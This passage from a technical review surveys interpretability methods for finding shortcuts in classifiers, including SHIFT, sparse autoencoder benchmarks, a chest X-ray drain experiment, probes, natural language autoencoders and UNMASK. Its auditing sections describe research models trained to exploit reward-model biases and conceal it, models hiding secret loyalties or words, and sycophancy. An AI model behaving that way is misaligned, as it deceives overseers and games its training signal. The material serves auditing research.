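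Choosing latents by measuring their effects on the balanced labelled examples gave the same accuracy on profession as having a person read the latents and choose, but a lower worst-group accuracy.

A simpler method also did fairly well. Marks and colleagues described each biography by its similarity to 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and trained a probe on those 20 numbers. The probe's accuracy was 83.3% on profession and 67.7% in its worst group. This method needs no dictionary, but it doesn't reveal what the original classifier was using.

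SHIFT needed no labels that separated gender from profession. But the people who judged the latents had planted the shortcut themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an auditor who didn't know about the shortcut would make the same decisions.

### Words that give gender away

Critics soon pointed out that this shortcut is unusually easy to remove. Of the 55 latents that SHIFT ablated, ten come from the autoencoder just after the word embeddings, where an activation depends only on the token, not its context. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, close to what the full method achieves without retraining. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

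The critics then removed gender without using any latents, by deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the confounded biographies. A probe trained on layer 1 of Pythia-70M scored 93.7% on profession and 89.2% in its worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, the layer used for SHIFT, deleting the words gave only 86.5% on profession, so part of the success on layer 1 comes from the choice of layer. With another language model, a probe on the word embeddings alone reached 92.7%.

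A dictionary whose latents detected only individual words could therefore pass the biographies test. The test provides little evidence about shortcuts that depend on the meaning of a whole passage, such as a reward model's preference for answers that agree with the user. The critics attribute this limitation to the dataset rather than to SHIFT, and suggest trying the method on reward models or lie detectors.

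Deleting gendered words also requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal it. But in this case, a list of the words that best separate the two sets of biographies would probably have revealed it too.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same biographies task to compare SHIFT with CircuitLasso, a new way of selecting latents. It reports that CircuitLasso needs fewer latents and much less computing time, especially on large models.

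### Turning the test into a benchmark

A person has to read dozens of latents to run SHIFT once, which is too slow for comparing hundreds of dictionaries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure and called the resulting score spurious correlation removal:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

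This score is 0 if ablation didn't help and 1 if it did as well as balanced training. It is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for the SHIFT result without retraining and 0.44 for the 55 neurons.

Researchers can choose the latents without a human reader in two ways. They can have Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which of the influential latents are irrelevant, or they can train a probe on the shortcut and take the latents that affect it most. The second method uses labels for the shortcut, so it tests whether the dictionary separates the shortcut from the task, but not whether an auditor could discover the shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the language model's judgement correlated at 0.81, and later work mostly uses the cheaper method with labels.

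They also introduced targeted probe perturbation, which works on data without a planted shortcut. Researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and delete the latents that matter most to one probe. The score is high if that probe gets much worse and the others don't. For example, if deleting the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 4, the score is 0.26.

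On Pythia-70M, a repair using a single TopK autoencoder in layer 4 brought accuracy on profession to 90%, whereas the older design needed autoencoders throughout the model to reach 88%.

The planted shortcut didn't work as intended on the larger Gemma-2-2B, because probes trained on male professors and female nurses mostly used profession. With a large batch size, they hardly used gender. Karvonen and colleagues changed the training settings until the probes used both. For the larger model, they also reversed the task, removing profession and measuring how well the probe then recognised gender. In one case, this raised its accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered its accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. This is a fair test of whether a dictionary separates two concepts, but it no longer resembles repairing a classifier that learned a shortcut without being made to.

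*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) then included both scores among eight tests run on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The nested dictionaries were better at removing spurious correlations on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, most other designs scored worse on this test as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Deleting more latents from the larger dictionaries didn't reverse this, so the likely causes are splitting and absorption, which spread a concept over more latents. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so an auditor who chose a dictionary by its reconstruction error could pick one that separates shortcuts less well.

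*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) casts doubt on both scores. Chanin ran the tests five times on the same dictionary. With 50 latents deleted, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, but two dictionaries tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as autoencoders trained longer. With only ten deleted, spurious correlation removal also fell during training for two of four autoencoders.

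Chanin also used artificial activations with known features. When the test deleted ten latents, the spurious correlation score correlated at 0.65 with how closely the dictionary's atoms matched the true features. With 500 deleted, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even with ten deleted, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

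*Aligned Training* (2026), published the same month as that advice, still uses spurious correlation removal to argue that a new training method separates concepts better. Given Chanin's results, a small lead on this benchmark is weak evidence that one dictionary is better than another. The benchmark's faults don't invalidate the original SHIFT result, which came from directly measuring a repaired classifier's accuracy.

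### The chest drain experiment

Fel and colleagues ran a more demanding test with a classifier trained to detect pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, in X-rays. The shortcut was the chest drain used to treat the condition, a tube that is clearly visible in the images. A drain is harder to remove from an X-ray than gender is from a biography, where it can be removed by deleting a few words.

The training set had 1,152 radiographs, one per patient, from the public CheXpert collection. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The test set had 100 patients: 25 with both, 25 with neither, 25 with only a collapsed lung, and 25 with only a drain. Fel and colleagues used RAD-DINO, an image network for radiographs, and trained only a linear readout on its averaged output, a list of 768 numbers.

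To look for the shortcut, they trained a TopK autoencoder on the network's output, with 12,288 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They kept the 120 latents that best separated training images with a collapsed lung from those without. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked at what each latent highlighted and scored the latent out of 10, without seeing any drain labels.

Latents were scored under two sets of instructions. One set was for scoring whether a latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 latents scored at least 8. The other was for scoring whether a latent marked a spurious cue instead of evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 latents scored at least 8. Both selections included latents for drains crossing the chest. The second, broader selection also included latents for electrocardiogram leads, text printed on the image and the black strip along its edge.

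The next step was to turn the selected latents into directions that the readout should not use:

1. Score each of 600 further radiographs by how strongly the selected latents fire on it.
2. Separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, take the 40% of images with the highest scores and the 40% with the lowest. Pair the images by rank, which gives 240 pairs.
3. Average the differences between the activations in each pair. This gives the main direction.
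4. Find the directions, perpendicular to the main one, along which the differences vary most, and add as many of them as desired.

Pairing images with the same diagnosis keeps most of the difference between healthy and collapsed lungs out of the directions. Finally, Fel and colleagues retrained the readout on the confounded radiographs, using the same reliance penalties as on Waterbirds.

Ordinary training on the confounded data gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, while training the same readout on balanced data gave 56.0%. The penalties closed most of that gap when they used a direction calculated from an automatic detector's drain labels, as did older methods that delete the direction from the activations. Some of the penalties matched or exceeded balanced training when they used several directions from the latents that Claude had selected. The broad instructions worked about as well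 as those that named tubes and drains.

This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can lead to the repair of a shortcut in realistic images, but the procedure relied on information that an auditor usually wouldn't have. Fel and colleagues chose the number of directions and the strength of the penalties by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which required drain labels. The 600 radiographs were also balanced, with 150 for each combination of lung and drain, so someone had already found the cases missing from the training data. Claude's broader instructions also mentioned medical equipment.

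The size of the improvement over balanced training is also uncertain. Each group in the test set has only 25 patients, so if a classifier's true accuracy in a group is 56%, chance will typically move the measured accuracy by about ten percentage points. The repaired readouts clearly improved on 33.3%, but a small lead over balanced training's 56.0% could be luck. Even balanced training got nearly half of the worst group wrong, so removing the shortcut didn't produce a good detector of collapsed lungs.

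### Why eight directions did better than one

Spans of eight directions gave better results than a single direction for both sets of latents and for pairs based on the detector's drain labels. One explanation is that drains vary in side, position and course. Suppose a drain on the left moves the activation by (1, 1) and one on the right moves it by (1, −1). If the images used to find the direction have equal numbers of each, the average difference is (1, 0).

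Now suppose that 75% of the drains in the training data are on the left, so the average effect of a drain in that data is (1, 0.5). A penalty along (1, 0) stops the readout from using the first coordinate, but the second is still 0.5 higher on average in images with a drain. Since every drain in the training data comes with a collapsed lung, the readout can lower its loss by giving the second coordinate a positive weight. A left drain then raises the score and a right drain lowers it, even though the measured reliance along (1, 0) is zero.

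To find the missing direction, we take the differences between pairs and subtract their average, (1, 0). This leaves (0, 1) for left drains and (0, −1) for right drains, so the missing direction is (0, 1). Penalising both directions removes the shortcut.

Fel and colleagues suggest that the extra directions may also help by covering other cues, such as the electrocardiogram leads and image borders. The spans contained almost all of the direction calculated from the detector's labels (projections of about 0.98 out of 1), so they added to that direction instead of replacing it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variation among drains and how much from other cues.

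*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) audits an aircraft classifier whose evidence is also spread over many latents. Suppressing one selected latent across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average. Blurring the parts of the image that the latents pointed to had a much larger effect.

But a wider span can also remove legitimate evidence. A drain helps the lung re-expand, so patients with a drain may have smaller collapses than those without one. Some differences between pairs could then reflect the size of the collapse, which the classifier should use. This is presumably one reason the number of directions has to be tuned, which is difficult without labelled examples of all four groups.

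### Repairs that use a few shortcut labels

Sometimes an auditor already suspects the shortcut and can label it in a small number of images. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tested a simple repair for this situation in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN, April 2026). They fine-tuned two older image networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, and trained an autoencoder on the second-to-last layer of each. They then zeroed the 1% of latents whose correlation with the shortcut's presence was highest, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged final layer.

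The tests used Waterbirds and a collection of skin images in which coloured bandages appear in half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The worst group in the skin images is malignant growths with a bandage, which a classifier may wrongly call harmless. The table compares the repair with a standard method that retrains the final layer on balanced examples. All figures are worst-group accuracies, with 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

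| Network and images | No repair | Latents off, 25 labels | Final layer retrained, 25 labels | Latents off, 200 labels | Final layer retrained, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| AlexNet, birds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

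The autoencoder was most useful for ResNet50 with few labels. On the skin images, it more than doubled worst-group accuracy, while retraining the final layer with so few examples lowered it. With 200 labels per group, the two methods were nearly equal on ResNet50. For AlexNet on the bird images, retraining was better at every number of labels tested, so how well the autoencoder works depends on the network as well as the number of labels.

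The repair also worked when the labels came from only one class. When the auditor labelled only benign images, 25 with a bandage and 25 without, ResNet50 reached 74.3% on malignant growths with a bandage. This would be useful in medicine, where the cases that expose a shortcut may be rare.

Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed roughly level until they had turned off more than 70% of the latents. They take this as a sign that the dictionary separates the shortcut from the task. It could also mean that many of the latents had little effect on the output to begin with. Nobody had to interpret the latents or guess the shortcut, so the study tests whether the method can repair a model, not whether it can help people discover a shortcut.

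### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A planted shortcut is probably easier to find than many natural ones. In the X-ray experiment, every training image of a collapsed lung also showed a drain, so latents for drains were bound to rank highly among those that separated the two classes. If only one patient in fifty had had a drain, the same latents might not have been among the top 120.

Researchers also tend to plant properties they can name and label, such as gender, water or a tube. They need the labels to measure worst-group accuracy, but this limits the test to properties people already have a word for. A hospital's scanner, for example, might leave a faint pattern that no auditor would recognise in the examples that most strongly activate a latent. When Kim and colleagues repaired ImageNet classifiers, they used shortcuts that had arisen naturally, but others had already identified those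 too.

Models trained on natural data don't always use properties that correlate strongly with the label. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a search for such correlations in MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10 with the label, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a similar model, used it. BERT relied on three other properties linked to contradiction, which RoBERTa did not use. An audit of one model may therefore be a poor guide to another trained on the same data.

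Tests with planted shortcuts also reveal little about false alarms. An auditor who knows that something is wrong can remove anything suspicious, and will often be right. Marks and colleagues removed 55 of 67 latents, and the broad instructions for the X-ray classifier led to 38 of 120 being flagged. To measure how often such judgements are wrong, researchers could give auditors a mix of confounded classifiers and classifiers trained on balanced data, without telling them which are which. A good auditor should find little to remove from the balanced ones.

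Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that researchers thought to define. The repaired X-ray classifier might rely less on drains but still use the text printed on the image. That wouldn't change the score unless the text were distributed differently across the four groups. Researchers can't define groups for a shortcut they haven't identified, so an auditor has no equivalent score for judging when a repair is finished.

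Fel and colleagues also worked on a problem that nobody had planted. During one stage of training, the language model OLMo 3 became more likely to abandon an answer when a user challenged it. A language model used to search the training examples flagged fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, and filtering the data reduced the behaviour only slightly. Penalizing reliance along a sycophancy direction kept the behaviour near its earlier level while preserving most of what the model gained from training. However, conversations that tested for the problem had already revealed it, and the direction came from a difference of means rather than a search through a dictionary.

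## Whether features find more than simpler tools do

Deleting pronouns and titles from the biographies worked about as well as SHIFT, which needed trained dictionaries and a person to read their latents. Whether a dictionary is worth the extra work depends largely on whether the auditor wants to check for a concept that someone has already named, such as gender in a résumé screener, or to discover a shortcut that nobody has suspected, such as a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner.

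### Checking for a concept that has a name

When a concept has a name, people can usually label examples of it and train a probe. The probe can use any direction in the activations, whereas a classifier trained on latents can use only the information that the autoencoder's encoder preserves. In the bird classifier whose dictionary has no atom for trees, neither a photograph with only trees nor an empty photograph activates any latents. A classifier trained on latents couldn't tell the two apart, however many labels it had, but a probe easily could, because the photographs have different activations.

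Latents might still help when labels are scarce or unreliable. An activation in a large language model has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on 20 examples can find many accidental patterns that fit them. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents can fit fewer such patterns. Sparse probing builds this kind of classifier by comparing each latent's average activation on examples with and without the concept, keeping the k latents with the largest differences, and fitting weights to those.

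Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse probes to a set of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe), would improve results. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders. The questions ranged from whether a name belongs to a basketball player to whether a headline made the front page. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data.

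With this rule, adding a method can lower the final test score. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.92 in validation and 0.91 on the test, while a sparse probe has 0.93 and 0.90. The researcher picks the sparse probe for its higher validation AUC, so the test AUC is 0.90 instead of 0.91. Choosing the best of many autoencoders by their test scores would have hidden such losses and made the latents look better than they were.

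| Setting | What Kantamneni and colleagues varied | Effect of using sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Slightly worse on average |
| Few examples | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No gain on average |
| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No gain on average |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
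| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with, for example, translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

One latent for mentions of a living room did much worse on translated text. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it fired on the English phrase and not at all on the French translation. Its label was too broad, since the latent responded to the concept only in English.

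Earlier work at Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents on a single dataset when it used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, latents beat ordinary probes on the last token 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The latents' share of wins fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

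### Bad labels and a final full stop

Latents come with descriptions, which should make them more useful for finding faults in a dataset than for classifying it. Kantamneni and colleagues found two such faults, and then found that logistic regression could reveal both.

One was in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent from an autoencoder with about a million latents seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. It also fired on some sentences that CoLA labelled grammatical, many of which turned out to be ungrammatical. To check, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In the original validation of CoLA, native speakers had disagreed with 13%. Sentences on which logistic regression disagreed with the labels were mostly ungrammatical too.

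However, on the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the latent was right more often than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. This is probably because the autoencoder was trained without the labels and so couldn't learn their mistakes, while logistic regression was trained on them.

The other fault was a shortcut in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single latent distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space, so a classifier trained on this dataset could do well by using the last character. Kantamneni and colleagues later ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have pointed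 to the same problem.

These cases show that the simpler method can expose the shortcut, but not that anyone using it alone would have noticed. The researchers looked at the probe's top tokens after they had found the full stops through a latent. A probe also gives only one direction, which may combine several cues. If a dataset had one shortcut in its punctuation and another in its topics, separate latents could show both, while the probe's strongest examples might show only the more common one.

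### Google DeepMind changes course

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested latents on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the classifiers on requests from other datasets, some with new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals). They expected a sparse probe to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately because it would rely on a few relevant concepts.

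An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on new requests, with an AUC above 0.999. The best single latents did worse. Sparse probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar requests but lost more accuracy on new ones than the ordinary probe did. Training the autoencoders further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Part of the gap came from information lost in reconstruction. An ordinary probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on new requests than one trained on the originals.

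Latents did help the team debug its data. One of the best latents at separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so what they learned from the latents also helped the ordinary probe. They thought they might never have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, but they cited the results on full stops as evidence that a simpler method could have worked.

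Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They cited other groups' disappointing results in steering models and removing knowledge from them, along with a growing list of known defects, and said this experiment alone would not have been enough. They still expected dictionaries to help with unexplained failures and did not call for the work to stop. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

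In a published reply, Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that the experiment tested interpretability in general. Even if a dictionary separated every concept perfectly, a classifier restricted to a few concepts might not handle new inputs better than an unrestricted one. On this view, the result is evidence against the idea that simple, readable classifiers generalise better, but not much evidence about whether the latents are good. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person inspect the latents and exclude irrelevant ones, as in SHIFT.

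The DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a useful dictionary should at least have come close. Both points seem right. The experiment can't show why the latents fell short, since the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature. But someone who needs a detector for harmful requests has good reason to start with a linear probe.

### The case for discovery

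Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, tried to reconcile these failures with the successes. Their argument has five steps:

1. In the tasks where sparse autoencoders did badly, such as detecting a concept or steering a model towards it, researchers specify the concept beforehand.
2. Such tasks have strong alternatives. A probe can learn from labels, and a language model can follow an instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents also contain less information than the activations they come from.
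3. In the tasks where sparse autoencoders did well, the concept is the result. Examples are finding what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it plans a rhyme.
4. Discovery requires a list of candidates that is short enough to search and precise enough to be useful. A dictionary supplies such a list, and the alternatives are worse at it.
5. Researchers can test each candidate afterwards, so a latent that misses some cases does less harm in discovery than in detection.

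Their main evidence for the claim about better lists is earlier work by the same group. Movva and colleagues trained an autoencoder on numerical summaries of headlines and picked the latents that best predicted engagement. They then had a language model label those latents and tested the resulting hypotheses. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

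The claim that simpler methods are worse at listing candidates is the weakest step in the argument, given the full stops and the bad grammar labels. A probe's strongest examples also provide a list of candidates, as do the words that best separate two classes. A dictionary probably gives a better list for some datasets but not others, and Peng and colleagues rely on only two main positive examples.

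Testing candidates afterwards can also only eliminate false suggestions, not reveal a shortcut that was never a candidate because it has no latent. Missing a shortcut may be the more serious error for an auditor.

The division into known and unknown concepts also leaves out the case Marks considers most important, where people can name a concept but have no data that isolates it. For example, a language model might give an answer because it believes the answer, or because it expects the user to believe it. The difference is easy to describe, but it may be hard to collect examples where the two reasons lead to different answers and people know which answer is right. A probe trained on ordinary examples could learn to detect either one. Gender in the biographies was a simple version of this problem. In the published discussion, another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since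 the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing data instead.

### Blind tests

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed testing auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden problem and other people try to find the problem without being told what it is.

The model in this game had learned to exploit reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Auditors could easily notice the chocolate in its recipes, but to win they had to find that the model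 was using what it had learned about reward models' errors to exploit them.

Auditors could win with or without a sparse autoencoder. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that worked in earlier rounds did so by leading auditors back to the incriminating training data. Marks later listed searching the training data by meaning among the simple methods that had done surprisingly well. An auditor who can find the Oxford documents by searching for "reward model" has little need for a latent that points to them.

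A person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and people differ in skill. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives these as reasons to use language models as auditors, since researchers can run a model many times with different tools.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had learned not to confess it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, another language model wrote many varied document openings, which the audited model continued without the usual chat format.

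That tool needs no access to activations. Latents from a sparse autoencoder gave little benefit for any type of model in the benchmark, and some other tools that use activations helped only with models that were easier to audit. But the auditor saw latents from just 50 general prompts, after automatic filtering. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an auditor often failed to make use of a tool even when its output contained good evidence. The latents may therefore have contained more useful information than this auditor's results show. The benchmark also tests for hidden behaviour in outputs, so it gives only indirect evidence about finding the inputs a classifier relies on.

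### Descriptions in place of a dictionary

A more recent method replaces the latents with ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation z and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ẑ. Training reduces the average of ‖z − ẑ‖², the same squared error as in a sparse autoencoder.

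The reconstructor can learn directly from this error, but the verbalizer can't, because its output is a sequence of separate words. Instead, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of one activation, and training favours those that led to better reconstructions. Without preparation, this tends to produce gibberish, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries that another model had written. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

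One of their examples is close to an audit of inputs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian early in the prompt, before the model reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This suggested that it was guessing the user's native language from weak cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and found such examples in the data.

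Language-model auditors also played the game with the reward-model exploiter. Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Those without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without access to the data. Their latents revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

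Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that sparse autoencoders helped in this game if their training data included the Oxford documents, and failed otherwise. The new test trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text, but the comparison wasn't quite equal, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and so already had some knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think its training drew out that knowledge. They also found that the old grading rules gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they changed the rules to give more.

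Simple search remained hard to beat where auditors could use it. Auditors who could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, did well without any descriptions. Those who could search all the training data did worse because they spent their time on the later stages. The descriptions did help this second group.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a bad description

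Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can therefore identify an activation while describing it wrongly. For example, a verbalizer might write "trees" when the activation represents an overcast sky, and "overcast sky" when it represents trees. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it can rebuild these activations perfectly even though every description is false.

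Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which barely affected the reconstructions. That rules out codes based on exact wording, but a code that consistently swaps meanings would survive translation. Starting from ordinary summaries makes a complete swap unlikely, but smaller errors are common, and the descriptions often quoted sentences or named people that did not appear in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable.

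An auditor can easily catch false statements about the text by reading it, but can't check statements about what influenced the answer that way. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested statements about influence directly. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. If the model chose the marked option but answered correctly when they removed the mark, the mark had influenced the answer. If the model gave the same wrong answer with and without the mark, the mark had not influenced it. A judge then tried to tell the two cases apart from a description of the activation at the last mark.

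The test measures how well descriptions reveal what the model relies on. The judge's score stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of several improved designs raised it, although some of them helped on other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in which tools that read activations were no better than reading the conversation at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor can make the edit and run the model instead of predicting the result.

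The descriptions do better at revealing information that a model has but doesn't report. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how these models' activations differed from the original model's. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone, so giving the text to a stronger model can be another simple alternative.

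### Searching the text and editing it

*UNMASK* (August 2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers without opening the model at all. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
2. The code runs on 5,000 labelled examples. The method keeps patterns that are clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, after correcting for the number of patterns tested.
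3. For each remaining pattern, it looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier gives that label unusually often.
4. A language model edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, the classifier relies on the pattern.

The association in step 2 is an odds ratio. Suppose 50 of the 100 sentence pairs containing "never" are contradictions, so the odds of a contradiction are 50 to 50, or 1. If 300 of the 900 pairs without "never" are contradictions, the odds for those pairs are 300 to 600, or 0.5. The odds ratio is then 1/0.5 = 2. In MNLI, the set of sentence pairs used in the main test, the ratio for "never" is 2.86.

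The search of MNLI found ten patterns, including several kinds of word overlap between the two sentences, negation, and the length of the second sentence. Edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Researchers had already documented overlap and negation as shortcuts in this dataset, so the method recovered known shortcuts without being given them. Retraining BERT with this information raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a test in which word overlap is misleading.

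The editing step also reduced false alarms. The statistics flagged ten word patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, and 13 of the 20 were common enough to test by editing. None of the 13 had a significant effect. *UNMASK* treats this as the right answer, because words of praise are legitimate evidence that a review is positive. The result may also be due to the edits themselves. Replacing "brilliant" with "superb" keeps the review positive, so a classifier that relies on words of praise would hardly react.

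The most useful comparison is with simpler ways of finding patterns. One test, on online comments labelled as toxic or not, applied the same repair to BERT using each method's patterns.

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0% |
| Statistics on single words | 64.8% |
| Language model's suggestions, unchecked | 65.1% |
| Single words with the statistical checks of step 2 | 68.2% |
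| *UNMASK* | 71.8% |

The top ten single words were all insults. The full method found patterns for six of the eight identity groups that the test uses, such as religions, without seeing any labels for them. It missed the other two, male and female, which are the kind of shortcut planted in the biographies. Its lead over single words also depended on how the model was retrained. With another retraining method, the patterns from single words gave 69.3% and those from the full method gave 66.0%. None of these comparisons included latents.

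Requiring each pattern to be a line of code makes the results easy to test but limits what the search can find. Sarcasm, tone and the topic of a passage are hard to express in code, and the method as published doesn't apply to images. An edit can also change more than its target. In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct answer. When several patterns occurred in one text, the editor usually removed them together, so the measured effect of each pattern may include part of the others' effects.

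### What each tool needs

| Tool | Labels | Access to activations | The model's training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | For the concept | Yes | No | Labelling examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | None to train it | Yes | Not essential, but rare concepts may need it | Training the dictionary and reading latents |
| Natural language autoencoder | None | Yes | No | Training two language models, then long descriptions |
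| Search by meaning | None | No | Yes | Indexing the data |
| Many varied prompts | None | No | No | Running the model many times |
| *UNMASK* | For the task | No | A labelled sample | Language-model calls for patterns and edits |

The methods differ greatly in how much compute they need. For Gemma 3 27B, the main training of a natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The verbalizer also has to start from a model that can write, so the method doesn't carry over directly to a chest X-ray classifier. Ready-made sparse autoencoders take almost no compute to try, but they exist mainly for popular open models.

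A hospital that buys such a classifier may have neither its activations nor its training data, in which case it can only edit images and see how the score changes. The developer has both, and can begin with the simpler searches, then train a dictionary if the classifier still makes errors that they don't explain. If someone already suspects chest drains and can label a few hundred of them, a probe will show more quickly than a dictionary would whether the classifier encodes them, and edited images will show whether it relies on them.

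## Reading neurons without a dictionary

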